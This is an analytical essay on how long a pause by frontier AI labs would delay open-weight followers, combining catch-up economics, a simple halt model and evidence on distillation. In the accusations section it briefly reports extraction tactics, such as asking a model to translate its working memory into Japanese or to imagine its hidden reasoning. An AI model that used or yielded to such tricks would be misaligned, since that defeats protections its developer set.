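These forward-looking gaps are about twice as long as the lag. One reason is that Mythos Preview was a large jump. Zhipu released GLM-5.1 on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Epoch AI scored it at 149.9, which was 11 points lower. That gap was well above the 8-point average for early 2026. The other reason is that the followers were improving more slowly. Zhipu was gaining 16.2 points a year and Moonshot 13.8, compared with 18 to 25 for Anthropic. At Zhipu's pace, closing an 11-point gap takes about eight months.

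The intervals in the table are too narrow because they leave out the uncertainty in the score of 161. Anthropic had published a score only on its own version of the index, and converting it gave a 90 percent interval of 158 to 166. At Moonshot's pace, each point takes 26 days, so Moonshot's date would fall in early October 2026 if the true score were 158 and in May 2027 if it were 166.

The estimate also depends on the starting date. Moonshot had a little over five months left to catch up when it announced Kimi K3 in July. The three forecasts range from 10 to 12.4 months if the count starts on February 24, when Anthropic's staff got access to Mythos Preview. scaling01 used the April date because it was uncertain whether the February version was the same model.

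Zhipu's own forecast is similar, though its chief executive has an obvious interest in making it. He told Elon Musk in June that Zhipu's GLM models would reach the Mythos class before the first quarter of 2027, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Template-driven GLM-5.2 design system wins through stable frontend patterns*.

Followers have already beaten these dates on the Artificial Analysis index. When Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro on its servers in October, the model scored 55. Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon all had 53, and only Claude Opus 5.5 was ahead, with 58, as Willison reported. Fable 5.1 is stronger than Mythos Preview on the ECI, so on the Artificial Analysis index a Chinese company passed the Mythos level less than seven months after April. The forecasts are for the ECI, where Kimi K3 had also done less well, so this result doesn't refute them. On scaling01's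 trend lines, Chinese models overtake American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027 and never do on the ECI.

The lag is also easy to misread when people don't say which capability they mean. In May 2026 Dario Amodei said China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) mentioned this estimate alongside the release of Kimi K3, which came ten weeks later. But Kimi K3 was weak at hacking, so its release is little evidence for or against his estimate.

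All these forecasts extend trends from a period when the frontier kept advancing and followers could learn from each new frontier model. They estimate how long followers would take to reach the Mythos level if leaders carried on as before. To estimate how long it would take during a halt, one has to assume how fast followers would improve once the leaders stopped.

### Two ways to count the time a halt buys

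Followers would have reached the frozen level after roughly one lag even without a halt, so the catch-up time isn't quite the time a halt gains. If a halt doesn't slow them at all, they get there on the same day either way.

The delay in first arrival applies to capabilities that no model has yet. Suppose the leaders would have taken six months to build a model that can design a new pathogen. If they halt and a follower builds such a model in ten months, the halt has delayed the danger's first appearance by four months.

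Which quantity matters depends on why the leaders stopped. If the frozen level is already dangerous, as with the hacking skills of Mythos Preview, the catch-up time is how long defenders have before the capability is in an open-weight model that nobody can recall. If the worry is a more capable model that doesn't exist yet, the relevant figure is how much the halt delays the first such model. The catch-up time is only part of that calculation, because followers still have to get from the frozen level to the dangerous one, and nobody will have shown them how.

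### How economists model catching up

Economists have spent decades studying a similar problem, how quickly poorer countries adopt the technology of richer ones. In *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (1966), Nelson and Phelps proposed two simple models to explain why education is most valuable when technology is changing. Better-educated American farmers, for instance, adopted new methods sooner than less-educated ones.

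In their first model, the technology in use equals the best technology known a fixed number of years ago, and more education shortens this delay. The open-weight objection similarly assumes that followers are where the frontier was four months ago. If the frontier stops, they reach it exactly four months later and then stop as well, because in this model followers only adopt what somebody else has discovered. The model therefore supports the objection's claim about catch-up time but contradicts its conclusion that greater dangers would still arrive.

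Nelson and Phelps found this model "not altogether satisfactory" because the delay was the same however profitable the unused techniques were. In their second model, followers improve in proportion to the size of the gap, because those further behind have more to adopt. If the leader advances steadily, the gap settles at a constant size, which is larger for a faster leader. If the leader stagnates, the gap shrinks toward zero but never quite closes, since these followers don't invent anything either.

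In Benhabib and Spiegel's (1994) model, countries grow through their own innovation as well as by catching up with a world leader. Their later paper, *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* (2002), traces the idea of catching up to the economist Alexander Gerschenkron and compares two forms of it. In one, the leader acts as a "locomotive", and every follower eventually grows at the leader's pace. In the other, followers that are very far behind can't use the leader's technology, so the weakest keep falling further behind.

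Data on 84 countries from 1960 to 1995 favored the second form. That form implied that 27 countries had too little education in 1960 to keep up with the United States, and 22 of them did fall further behind. The leading Chinese AI companies, by contrast, are able to keep up. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. The locomotive version is therefore the better starting point for these companies, though it may overstate how well smaller open-weight developers can keep up.

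### A simple model of a halt

The same reasoning gives a rough model of an AI halt, in the tradition of Nelson and Phelps and of Benhabib and Spiegel. The model uses round numbers for illustration and is not a forecast or a published result.

Suppose the frontier gains g points of capability a month. Followers gain s points a month from their own work, plus an amount that depends on how far behind they are:

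followers' monthly gain = s + k × gap

Here s is the independent rate, the speed at which followers would improve with no moving frontier to learn from. The number k is the share of the gap they close each month by learning from the frontier, whether by distilling its models, reading its research or hiring its people.

While the leaders keep going, the gap grows by g each month and shrinks by the followers' gain. It stops changing when the two are equal, that is, when g = s + k × gap. Solving for the gap gives

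steady gap = (g − s) / k

The lag is the time the frontier needed to cover that distance, so it equals the gap divided by g:

lag = (1/k) × (1 − s/g)

Now the leaders stop. Followers at first continue at their old pace, g, because the gap is as large as it was the day before. As the gap closes, they have less to learn from and slow down. By the time they reach the frozen level, nothing is left to copy and their pace has fallen to s. Each point gained lowers the pace by k, so the pace falls fastest at the beginning, when followers are gaining the most points. A quantity that falls in proportion to its own size decays exponentially, here at the rate k. The catch-up time is the time it takes to decay from g to s:

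catch-up time = (1/k) × ln(g/s)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Dividing this by the lag removes k:

catch-up time / lag = ln(g/s) / (1 − s/g)

The ratio depends only on s/g, the followers' independent rate of progress as a share of the frontier's rate. The ratio approaches 1 as s approaches g, and it grows without limit as s approaches zero.

This example uses the averages that Epoch AI reported for the first five months of 2026, a lag of 4 months and a gap of 8 points, so g is 2 points a month. The table shows four followers with this lag. On its own, the first improves almost as fast as the frontier does, and the last improves only a tenth as fast. The following sections explain the other columns.

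| Independent rate as a share of the frontier's pace (s/g) | Catch-up time | Delay in first arrival of a danger 12 points above the frozen level | Lead left after a 3-month halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 1 | 4 months | 4 months | 1 month |
| 0.5 | 5.5 months | 11.5 months | 1.5 months |
| 0.25 | 7.4 months | 25 months | 1.7 months |
| 0.1 | 10.2 months | 64 months | 1.8 months |

The catch-up time is longer than the lag in every row but the first, though not by a large factor. Followers that would move at half the frontier's pace on their own catch up in 5.5 months. Those that would move at a tenth of its pace need only about ten months, because they can copy most of what they have to learn. In that slower case, half of the 8-point gap closes in the first 2.7 months, and the other half takes 7.6.

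A pace of 2 points a month is on the high side. Epoch AI found that the frontier had gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, or 1.2 a month. At that pace, an 8-point gap would be a lag of nearly 7 months. Epoch's stricter rule on ties gives a lag of 6 months. The catch-up times are proportional to the lag, so with a 6-month lag they would be 6, 8.3, 11.1 and 15.3 months.

Before the halt, all four followers are 8 points and 4 months behind and gain 2 points a month, so we can't infer anything about s from a measured lag. A company could be four months behind because it does everything itself and started four months late, or because it discovers little and copies quickly. Better benchmarks can't settle which is true; we need evidence on how much followers get from frontier models' outputs, from the leaders' ideas and researchers, and from shared computing power.

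### Unreleased models during a halt

In the model, followers learn from whatever frontier they can see. But a halt to capability research freezes the internal frontier, and followers can't easily copy an AI system that nobody outside the company can use. Anthropic's delay in releasing Mythos-level capability to the public amounted to about 6 to 8 points, as estimated above. Suppose the internal frontier is 7 points ahead of the public one when the halt begins, so that followers have 15 points to gain in all.

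If followers improve just as fast alone (s = g), they need 7.5 months to catch up, whether or not the leaders release their internal models. If they improve half as fast alone (s = g/2), releasing those models on the first day of the halt cuts the catch-up time from 12.5 months to about 8.4, because followers can learn from them. Without the release, followers take 5.5 months to reach the public frontier and another 7 to cover the rest on their own.

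Under these assumptions, a halt that also stops releases could last about four months longer before followers reach the frozen level. The leaders would lose revenue, and the public would go without the better models.

### Dangers above the frozen level

Suppose the feared capability lies 12 points above the frozen level. Without a halt, the frontier would gain 2 points a month and reach it in 6 months.

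With an indefinite halt, followers first have to reach the frozen level and then gain another 12 points alone. If their independent rate equals the frontier's pace, they need 4 months and then 6, a total of 10. The halt has delayed the danger by 4 months, exactly the lag. If s is half of g, they need 5.5 months and then 12, a total of 17.5, and the delay is 11.5 months. In general,

delay in first arrival = catch-up time + distance × (1/s − 1/g)

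where the distance is the number of points between the frozen level and the danger.

The second term matters more the further a dangerous capability is above the frozen level. When s is half of g, each additional point adds half a month to the delay, so a capability 2 points above the frozen level would arrive 6.5 months late, and one 24 points above it would arrive 17.5 months late. If open-weight models advance at a quarter of the frontier's pace, a capability 12 points above the frozen level arrives more than two years late. At a tenth of the pace, the delay is more than five years, but that figure shouldn't be taken seriously because no AI trend has stayed the same for that long.

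The two measures can therefore give very different impressions of the same halt. Halving s from g to g/2 lengthens the catch-up time by only six weeks but nearly triples the delay for a danger 12 points up. Critics who correctly cite a short catch-up time may still greatly underestimate how much a halt would delay dangers that don't exist yet.

An indefinite halt also changes who gets the dangerous capability first. Without a halt, the capability appears in a closed model at 6 months and in an open-weight one at 10. If the halt doesn't affect followers, and the follower publishes its model, the capability first appears at 10 months in an open-weight model. The halt then delays the capability by four months, but it also removes the four months in which only a few companies would have had it and defenders could have studied it in a form that its developer could still switch off. If s is instead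 half of g, the open-weight version arrives 7.5 months later than it would have without a halt.

A halt buys only as much time as the lag if followers don't depend on the frontier at all. If they depend on it to any degree, the halt buys more time. This is true even with a fixed copying delay, as in the first Nelson–Phelps model, where followers reach the frozen level after a time equal to the lag but never go beyond it.

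### A halt that ends

Most proposed halts are temporary, so the leaders will want to know how much of their lead would remain afterward. After a three-month halt, followers unaffected by it have gained 6 of the 8 points, leaving the leaders 2 points ahead, or one month of frontier progress. If s is half of g, followers gain 5 points and the leaders keep 3, or a month and a half.

The difference is small because followers slow down only as they run out of things to copy. A complete halt of six weeks, the length of Anthropic's training delay, would leave the leaders 2.5 months ahead if followers advance independently and 2.6 months ahead if they depend on copying. The leaders can therefore expect a short halt to reduce their lead by nearly the length of the halt, however much followers depend on them.

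After the halt, followers whose progress doesn't depend on the leaders keep the ground they gained, and the lead stays at one month indefinitely. Followers who do depend on the leaders have less to copy because the gap is smaller, so the leaders pull away again. With s at half of g, the leaders regain half of the 5 lost points in about 5.5 months. They may also progress unusually fast at first if they spent the halt collecting ideas they couldn't yet use.

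If the leaders resume at their old pace, a temporary halt delays the first arrival of a danger by the length of the halt, up to the delay an indefinite halt would produce. That maximum is 4 months when followers are unaffected. A fifth or sixth month adds no delay, because by then followers have passed the leaders' frozen level and will reach the danger first. After six months, followers would be two months ahead. When s is half of g, the leaders would lose the overall lead after 5.5 months, but they could halt for up to 11.5 months before a follower became the first to reach a danger 12 points up.

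A government that halted for three months to find out how much followers depend on the frontier would probably learn very little from the scores. The remaining gap would be 2 points if followers were unaffected, 3 if s were half of g, and 3.6 if s were a tenth of g. Those gaps differ by less than 2 points, while Epoch AI's 90 percent range for a single model, Kimi K2.6, was nearly 11 points wide.

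### Where the model is too simple

The model treats the independent rate as fixed, but followers can choose how to spend their effort. Benhabib and Spiegel ask why anyone would pay to innovate if technology flows from the leader for free, and answer partly that imitation also costs money and takes time. In one version of their model, a follower assigns all its skilled people to imitation while the gap is large and moves them to innovation once the gap is small enough. AI companies might do the same in a halt. A company with nothing left to distill or reproduce could use the same researchers and chips to develop new methods, so its independent rate would rise just when it began to matter. An estimate of s based on how little followers invent today would then be too low.

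The followers' rate of progress could also fall. A halt might cut them off from chips, or their governments might impose limits of their own. Investors might lose interest once the leaders had stopped. They might instead invest more, because the followers would have a better chance of taking the lead.

Capability also varies by skill. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the general ECI and 170 on a version for mathematics. On a version for software engineering it scored 164, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. Open-weight models are similarly uneven. Applying the same ratios to the 6 to 7 month lag that Barry found in hacking gives a catch-up time of about 8.3 to 9.7 months at s = g/2. But s probably varies by skill too. Developers can train models on programming endlessly using automatic tests, so followers may need little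 help from the frontier there. A follower could reach one dangerous capability early while remaining behind in general.

Equal scores don't make two developers equally powerful. A company with fewer or older chips can run fewer copies of its model, and each copy runs more slowly. scaling01 gives this as one reason to think both gaps understate the American lead. The difference in computing power matters a good deal in a contest between states, but less for the risk that one person with a rented server misuses a downloaded model.

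Real progress also comes in jumps, while the model assumes a steady gap. In 2026 the gap on the ECI shrank from about 11 points when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview to 5 on September 1. After a halt on September 1, unaffected followers would have needed 2.5 months to catch up, and followers with s at half of g would have needed 3.9 months. After a halt on the day of the Mythos Preview announcement, they would have needed 5.5 and 6.9 months. So the date of a halt can affect the catch-up time more than how dependent followers are. Followers' releases are irregular too, so an open-weight model might reach the frozen level some months later than a smooth curve suggests, and then go well past it.

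Some jumps change the trend. Epoch AI found that the frontier's gains rose from 6 points a year to 14 after OpenAI introduced reasoning models in September 2024. A closed developer started each of the three eras that Cloutier and colleagues describe. If the next dangerous capability requires another invention of this kind, followers would have to make it themselves during a halt. They might need years, or one of them might manage it in a month, and an average monthly rate of gain doesn't reflect that uncertainty.

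AI's growing part in AI research could make the model wrong in either direction. Suppose the leaders' own models double their pace of progress from 2 to 4 points a month, and the leaders halt three months later. Fully independent followers, who keep gaining 2 points a month, are 14 points behind at the halt. Their lag is still 4 months, because the frontier passed their present level a month before it sped up, but they need 7 months to catch up. So even for independent followers, the lag equals the catch-up time only if the leaders' pace was steady before the halt. METR estimated an acceleration at Anthropic, so this problem is not just hypothetical.

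The opposite could happen once the halt is under way. Followers could use the frozen frontier models for their own research, as long as the leaders kept offering them to customers. After catching up, they would have equally good models of their own and wouldn't need anyone's permission to use them. If this doubled their independent rate of progress from 1 point a month to 2 when they reached the frozen level, a danger 12 points above that level would arrive 5.5 months late instead of 11.5. If the rate rose to 4 points a month, the delay would be 2.5 months, which is shorter than the lag.

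## Whether followers would slow without new frontier models to distill

US officials and Anthropic regard distillation as a main reason Chinese models are only months behind. Several researchers who build open-weight models think distillation saves Chinese companies time and money, but that those companies would manage without it. The disagreement matters because a halt would leave them with no new frontier models to distill.

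### How distillation works

Distillation originally meant training a model to match the probabilities another model assigns to possible outputs. Outsiders can't do this with Claude or GPT because the companies that sell access to them don't reveal the necessary information. Followers instead collect text that a stronger model writes and train their own model to predict it. Nathan Lambert, who used to work on the Allen Institute for AI's open Olmo models, explained this in February 2026 in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*.

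Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that a follower first needs prompts, typically about a million, and that getting good ones is often the hardest part. The follower sends them to the stronger model (the teacher), records the responses and filters out the bad ones. It then trains its own model (the student) to reproduce the remaining responses, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Some Chinese models introduce themselves as Claude, and Lambert thinks they learned this by imitating Claude's text.

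The most valuable text to distill is the teacher model's step-by-step reasoning. US companies usually hide it or show customers only a summary, so followers look for other ways to get it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out.

A student model can learn far more from a teacher model's reasoning than from its answers alone. In an experiment in *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained a small open-weight model, Llama-3.2-3B, on output from GPT, Claude and Gemini models. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the student scored 0.8 percent before training, 3.4 percent after training on questions and answers, and 52 to 55 percent after training on the teachers' reasoning. On the harder MATH benchmark, questions and answers alone raised its score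 from 1 to 11.3 percent, and reasoning raised it to only 12.1 to 16.3 percent. Reasoning therefore helped the student much more on easy problems than on hard ones, though results from a model this small are weak evidence of what a company like Moonshot could achieve. The student also learned something from summaries of the reasoning, so hiding the full reasoning only partly protects a teacher.

A follower can also use a stronger model to clean its existing data or judge its own model's work. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that while any program can check a sum, it takes a very capable model to judge whether another model has correctly converted a large piece of software into a different programming language. Anthropic caught DeepSeek using Claude as a judge. Lambert doubts that Chinese companies do much of this with the strongest models, because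 it would cost too much and the results are messy.

### What followers still have to do themselves

Imitating another model's output mostly gives a model a starting point. Most of the large gains now come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training reinforces whatever led to correct solutions. Beren, who works at Zyphra, an AI company that distills other models, points out in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) that the model being trained has to make these attempts itself. Generating them takes most of the computing power in reinforcement learning, according to Lambert, and a follower can't avoid that computation by using another company's output.

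Followers also need a wide variety of problems and automatic checks their model can't cheat. Beren thinks these are usually the real bottlenecks, and access to Claude's reasoning does little to remove them.

Followers could even do without examples from a stronger model to start from. DeepSeek trained one version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it examples of reasoning. This worked, though the process was less efficient and the resulting model had some quirks. If a model solves too few problems to learn from, its developer can have it try each one many times, keep the best attempts and train on those. This takes more computing power than training on a stronger model's outputs.

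Lambert thinks distillation is most useful when a model moves into a field where it has little ability yet. His example is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which US companies are far ahead. A follower trying to go beyond the frozen level would often be moving into such fields, but with no stronger model to learn from.

### The argument in "America First"

In August 2026 the essay *America First* used claims about distillation to argue that the United States might be able to slow AI worldwide without a treaty. It pointed out a tension between two common beliefs, sometimes held by the same people: that China would overtake the US if American companies slowed down, and that Chinese companies make progress by copying American models. If Chinese companies depend on copying, slowing the American models should slow the Chinese ones as well.

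The author adds that American companies could slow the release of new capabilities while continuing internal research at close to the usual pace. Followers would then have less to copy, and the companies would keep their lead. This would address the fear of losing to China, but, like any halt on releases, it wouldn't prevent accidents inside the companies.

The author admitted that the argument was "all speculation" with little evidence behind it. The essay relied mainly on social media posts, including independent researcher Gavin Leech's rough estimate of what contributed to Kimi K3's abilities. The author didn't know how confident Leech was in his figures, and called for someone to measure how much of each foreign release comes from public American models.

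Evidence that copying helps followers is also not enough to support the argument, because they may still make progress without it. If they make any, a long enough American halt would delay dangerous capabilities but eventually let a Chinese company take the lead.

### The accusations and the replies

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

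Lambert estimated that the exchanges came to 150 to 400 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. He thought that was enough to meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training, since Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens for supervised fine-tuning. But he thought DeepSeek's share was too small to noticeably affect its next model.

The campaigns have since grown. Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes newer ones. They involved nearly 200 million exchanges, according to the Ukrainian news article *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic attributed 151 million of these, made from May to July, to the Chinese technology group Alibaba. In one case, the attackers got a model to reveal its reasoning by asking it to translate its working memory into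 Japanese.

The same month, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy and said that it significantly shortened development. OpenAI then accused Moonshot of distillation on a wide scale (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

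In the best-known dispute, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot on July 22 of building Kimi K3 by covertly distilling American models, including Claude Fable 5. A Moonshot employee replied sarcastically that the company must have trained a frontier model in the 15 days since Fable's public release, according to *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026). Other AI experts complained that Kratsios had given no evidence and pointed out that nobody holds a copyright on a model's output. China responded that its AI companies had made their progress independently, according to *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (The News International, 2026).

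The timing argument is good, even though scaling01's dates put 37 days between the releases of Fable 5 and Kimi K3. Lambert also thinks Fable 5 came too late to help train K3. But the argument defends Moonshot only against the charge about Fable. The 3.4 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February were with earlier Claude models and happened early enough to help train a model announced in July.

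### How much distillation is worth

Reports of millions of exchanges show that Chinese companies want American models' output, but they don't measure how much that output improves the companies' own models. Neither the U.S. agencies nor Anthropic gave an estimate of the improvement, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) noted in October.

The best attempt to estimate the benefit is Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026), which looks at what happened when DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 to teach smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. AIME and MATH test mathematics, and GPQA tests graduate-level science. Size is the number of weights a model uses at a time.

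| Model | Size | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B (student) | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B (student) | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B (student) | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B (student) | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student came close to its teacher, R1, in mathematics and was about 9 points behind in science. None of the students matched R1, and the smallest scored less than half as high as R1 on AIME and GPQA. A model's size therefore limits how much it can learn from a teacher, though this would be less of a problem for Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 is very large.

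Epoch AI estimates that distilled models would have needed several times as much pretraining compute to reach their GPQA scores without distillation, and at least hundreds of times as much to reach their MATH scores. It considers these savings too narrow to represent general ability. Olmo 3, whose developers used distillation as one of several methods, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Epoch treats this sixfold saving as an upper bound on what distillation contributed. OpenAI's small models are probably several times smaller than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time.

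Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a developer reach roughly the same general ability with several times less compute, but not ten times less, which is about the advantage the leading companies have. It says the evidence is weak and that distilled models may do better on benchmarks than in practice. The estimate doesn't translate directly into months of lag, because a company that lost this saving could spend more on compute, wait longer or accept a weaker model.

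Nobody has directly measured distillation's share of open-weight progress. CNAS says this would require training the same large model twice, with and without the distilled data. Outsiders have neither the models nor the data, and the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't help much. Chinese models are closer to American ones in programming and science than in abstract puzzles. This could be because Chinese companies copied the skills that are easiest to copy, or because they concentrated on skills that customers pay for.

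scaling01 looked for a point at which Chinese models began to improve unusually fast. On the Artificial Analysis index, they have improved faster than American models since the period between August and October 2025. Distillation might explain that, but so might the fact that catching up is easier than going first, or training aimed at the skills the index tests. scaling01 concluded only that distillation contributed something.

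CNAS also argues that companies in such a competitive market wouldn't put so much effort into distillation if it didn't work. That is persuasive evidence that distillation is worth more than it costs, but weaker evidence of what the companies would do without it. According to Beren, developers prefer to learn from models because hiring human experts to write out solutions is slow and far more expensive, not because experts are unavailable.

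### Anthropic's estimate and its interests

In a July 2026 Anthropic statement on open-weight models, Amodei said that distillation can't give China AI as good as or better than America's, but can bring it to within a few months of the American frontier. He didn't estimate the lag without distillation. In an earlier paper, *2028* (2026), Anthropic expected an American lead of 12 to 24 months if the US both stopped distillation and closed the loopholes in its chip controls, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. Anthropic thus expects the two measures together to add perhaps a year or more to the lead, but the forecast doesn't show how much would come from stopping distillation alone.

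Anthropic has a commercial interest in these claims, as it does in its other warnings about open-weight rivals, because measures against distillation would protect what it sells. The claims also support the chip controls it advocates, since they explain how Chinese companies can do well even if chips matter. Amodei denies that he wants to protect Anthropic's business and says the company has never supported a ban on open-weight models. Anthropic's figures for the number of accounts come from its own records and are more reliable than its view that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on American models.

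Its critics have interests too. Lambert has spent years building open models and wants them to succeed, and Beren's company uses distillation. Their technical points about reinforcement learning don't depend on those interests, since DeepSeek published its results for R1.

### The case that followers could manage without it

Lambert considers Kimi K3 evidence that Chinese companies can do "more than just fast following". He judged in Interconnects, after Moonshot announced the model, that distillation of American models had contributed a fairly small amount at most. Moonshot had changed how the model handles long texts and how information passes between its layers. It had also increased the number of specialized parts, called experts, to 896, though the model uses only 16 at a time. Moonshot says these changes, together with better data and training methods, made training about 2.5 times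 as efficient as for Kimi K2.

The 2.5-fold gain is of the same order as Epoch AI's guess for distillation, though the two figures measure different things and the first is Moonshot's claim about its own product. Moonshot could not have obtained these design changes by collecting Claude's answers. But it did build on published research, so Kimi K3 is better evidence about dependence on American models than about dependence on other people's ideas.

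A lack of training data may be the main reason for distilling. Kevin Xu visited most of China's leading AI companies before writing Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* in mid-2026. He found no developed industry there like the American one, in which companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor pay experts to produce training material. One team told him it had tried Chinese suppliers and found the quality poor. CNAS sees this shortage as a sign that China depends on distillation. Xu disagrees because he thinks supplying data is a fairly simple business that would grow if AI companies needed it. He expects the end of distillation to be "a temporary setback" for some companies.

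Xu also expected divisions of large technology groups, such as Alibaba's, to need distillation less than independent companies like Moonshot, because they can use data from their groups' other businesses. A few months later, Anthropic attributed the largest distillation campaign against Claude to Alibaba, so a company with its own data can evidently still want Claude's. Having that data may still make losing access to Claude less of a setback.

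Xu's prediction is plausible in the long run. American companies had no stronger models to learn from when they reached the frontier, and relied partly on human experts. But they have spent years and billions of dollars building their supply of experts. Lambert has heard of a growing data industry in China, though its budgets are far below Anthropic's. It is therefore uncertain how long Chinese companies would take to replace distillation, and that affects how much time a halt buys more than whether they could eventually replace it.

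### Halts that leave the models on sale

If companies stop research or training but keep selling their existing models, followers can keep learning from those models. Lambert, for instance, thought Fable 5 could still help with Chinese models after Kimi K3.

Geographic restrictions do little to prevent distillation. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, but resellers provide access through networks of accounts, one of which had more than 20,000 accounts at once. Lambert thinks preventing distillation entirely is almost impossible while companies sell access to their best models. During a halt, followers could therefore probably still get access to any model that remained on sale to businesses elsewhere.

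Distillation can help followers match the models on sale, but it can't by itself take them much further. However, a student model can overtake its teacher if its developer keeps only the best answers, combines several teachers or adds reinforcement learning. Lambert notes that Anthropic's smaller Sonnet model was once better than its larger Opus model, which he attributes largely to good distillation from Opus. Followers could also generate training data with their own models once those models were as good as the halted ones.

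A halt on releases alone has much the same effect on followers, though Xu doubts that delayed or restricted releases would slow China much.

Some of the dangerous capabilities a halt is meant to prevent are harder to distill directly. US companies try to stop their public models from helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, so followers can't easily collect examples of that work. They can still collect examples of ordinary programming, which is a large part of hacking skill. In biology, followers might depend less on American models than they do for general ability, or they might not have learned much from those models so far.

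### A shutdown of the leading models

If the leading companies also withdrew the models they sell, followers would immediately lose their strongest teacher models. They could no longer ask new questions or use Claude to judge their models' work, but they would keep the answers they had already collected. If the nearly 200 million exchanges in Anthropic's newer count were as long as Lambert assumed for the earlier ones, they would contain 2 to 5 trillion tokens. Epoch AI says about 4 billion tokens were enough to distill R1.

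The usefulness of the exchanges depends on more than their number, since many probably cover similar topics and come from models that are already out of date. A follower that found its model weak in some field might have no suitable exchanges in its archive.

Followers could also learn from one another's open-weight models. CNAS expects Chinese companies to distill freely from whichever of them is ahead. Lambert adds that the strongest model often isn't the best teacher, and that open-weight models may be easier to distill from. A shutdown would therefore slow the weaker followers least. The strongest follower would have no better model to learn from, and its progress determines when an open-weight model reaches the frozen level.

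### What the disagreement amounts to in months

The simple model of a halt shows roughly how much these differences matter. The table uses the earlier example, in which followers are 8 points and 4 months behind, the frontier had been gaining 2 points a month, and the danger is 12 points above the frozen level. It assumes that followers benefit from the frontier only through distillation and that all the leading models are on sale when the halt begins. In a shutdown, followers slow to their independent rate on the first day.

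| Share of followers' pace that comes from distillation | Catch-up time, models on sale | Catch-up time, models shut down | Delay in first arrival, models on sale | Delay in first arrival, models shut down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| A fifth | 4.5 months | 5 months | 6 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 5.5 months | 8 months | 11.5 months | 14 months |
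| Three quarters | 7.4 months | 16 months | 25 months | 34 months |

Lambert's view of Kimi K3 would fit a share of a fifth or less. The US agencies' description suggests half or more, though neither source gave a figure. If the models stay on sale, raising the share from a fifth to half adds only a month to the catch-up time, but it adds 5.5 months to the delay of the more distant danger. A shutdown would make little difference if Lambert is right and a large difference if the agencies are. The shutdown figures are probably too high because they ignore that followers could still train on stored answers and learn from open-weight models.

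They also assume that followers never find a replacement. Suppose instead that a shutdown halves followers' pace for six months, until Chinese data suppliers and the followers' own models make up the loss. Followers gain 6 points in those months instead of 12, which sets them back three months. They reach the frozen level after 7 months, and the danger 12 points above it arrives 7 months late, compared with 14 if their pace stayed halved. A danger 24 points above the frozen level would also arrive 7 months late, because followers would already be back at their old pace.

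## Whether followers would slow without the frontier's ideas and researchers

A company could stop training on American models' output and still depend on American research. Developers learn how the best models work from papers and leaks, from seeing that something can be done, and from people they hire away from the leaders. In the simple model of a halt, this learning is part of k, the share of the gap that followers close each month by copying, and their own discoveries are part of s, their independent rate.

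### How ideas reach followers

Many ideas reach followers through ordinary publication. Interconnects traces one that ended up in Moonshot's Kimi K3, a frontier-scale model. Language models normally compare each word of a text with every earlier word, which takes a lot of computation in long texts. In late 2024 researchers published a method that needs less, Gated Delta Networks, which drew heavily on academic work. By July 2026 Moonshot had developed its own variant and used it in K3, and Alibaba had switched to a related design. A halt by the leading companies wouldn't interrupt this supply of ideas unless it also covered universities.

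The history of GPT-3 shows how much followers can learn from a successful demonstration. OpenAI published the model in May 2020, and Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* traces the models that came after it. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computing power, but they had not known that such a model would be so useful, or that making models larger would improve them so predictably. The first successful attempt to replicate GPT-3 openly, Meta's OPT-175B, took 23 months. For most developers the main obstacle was compute, followed by expertise.

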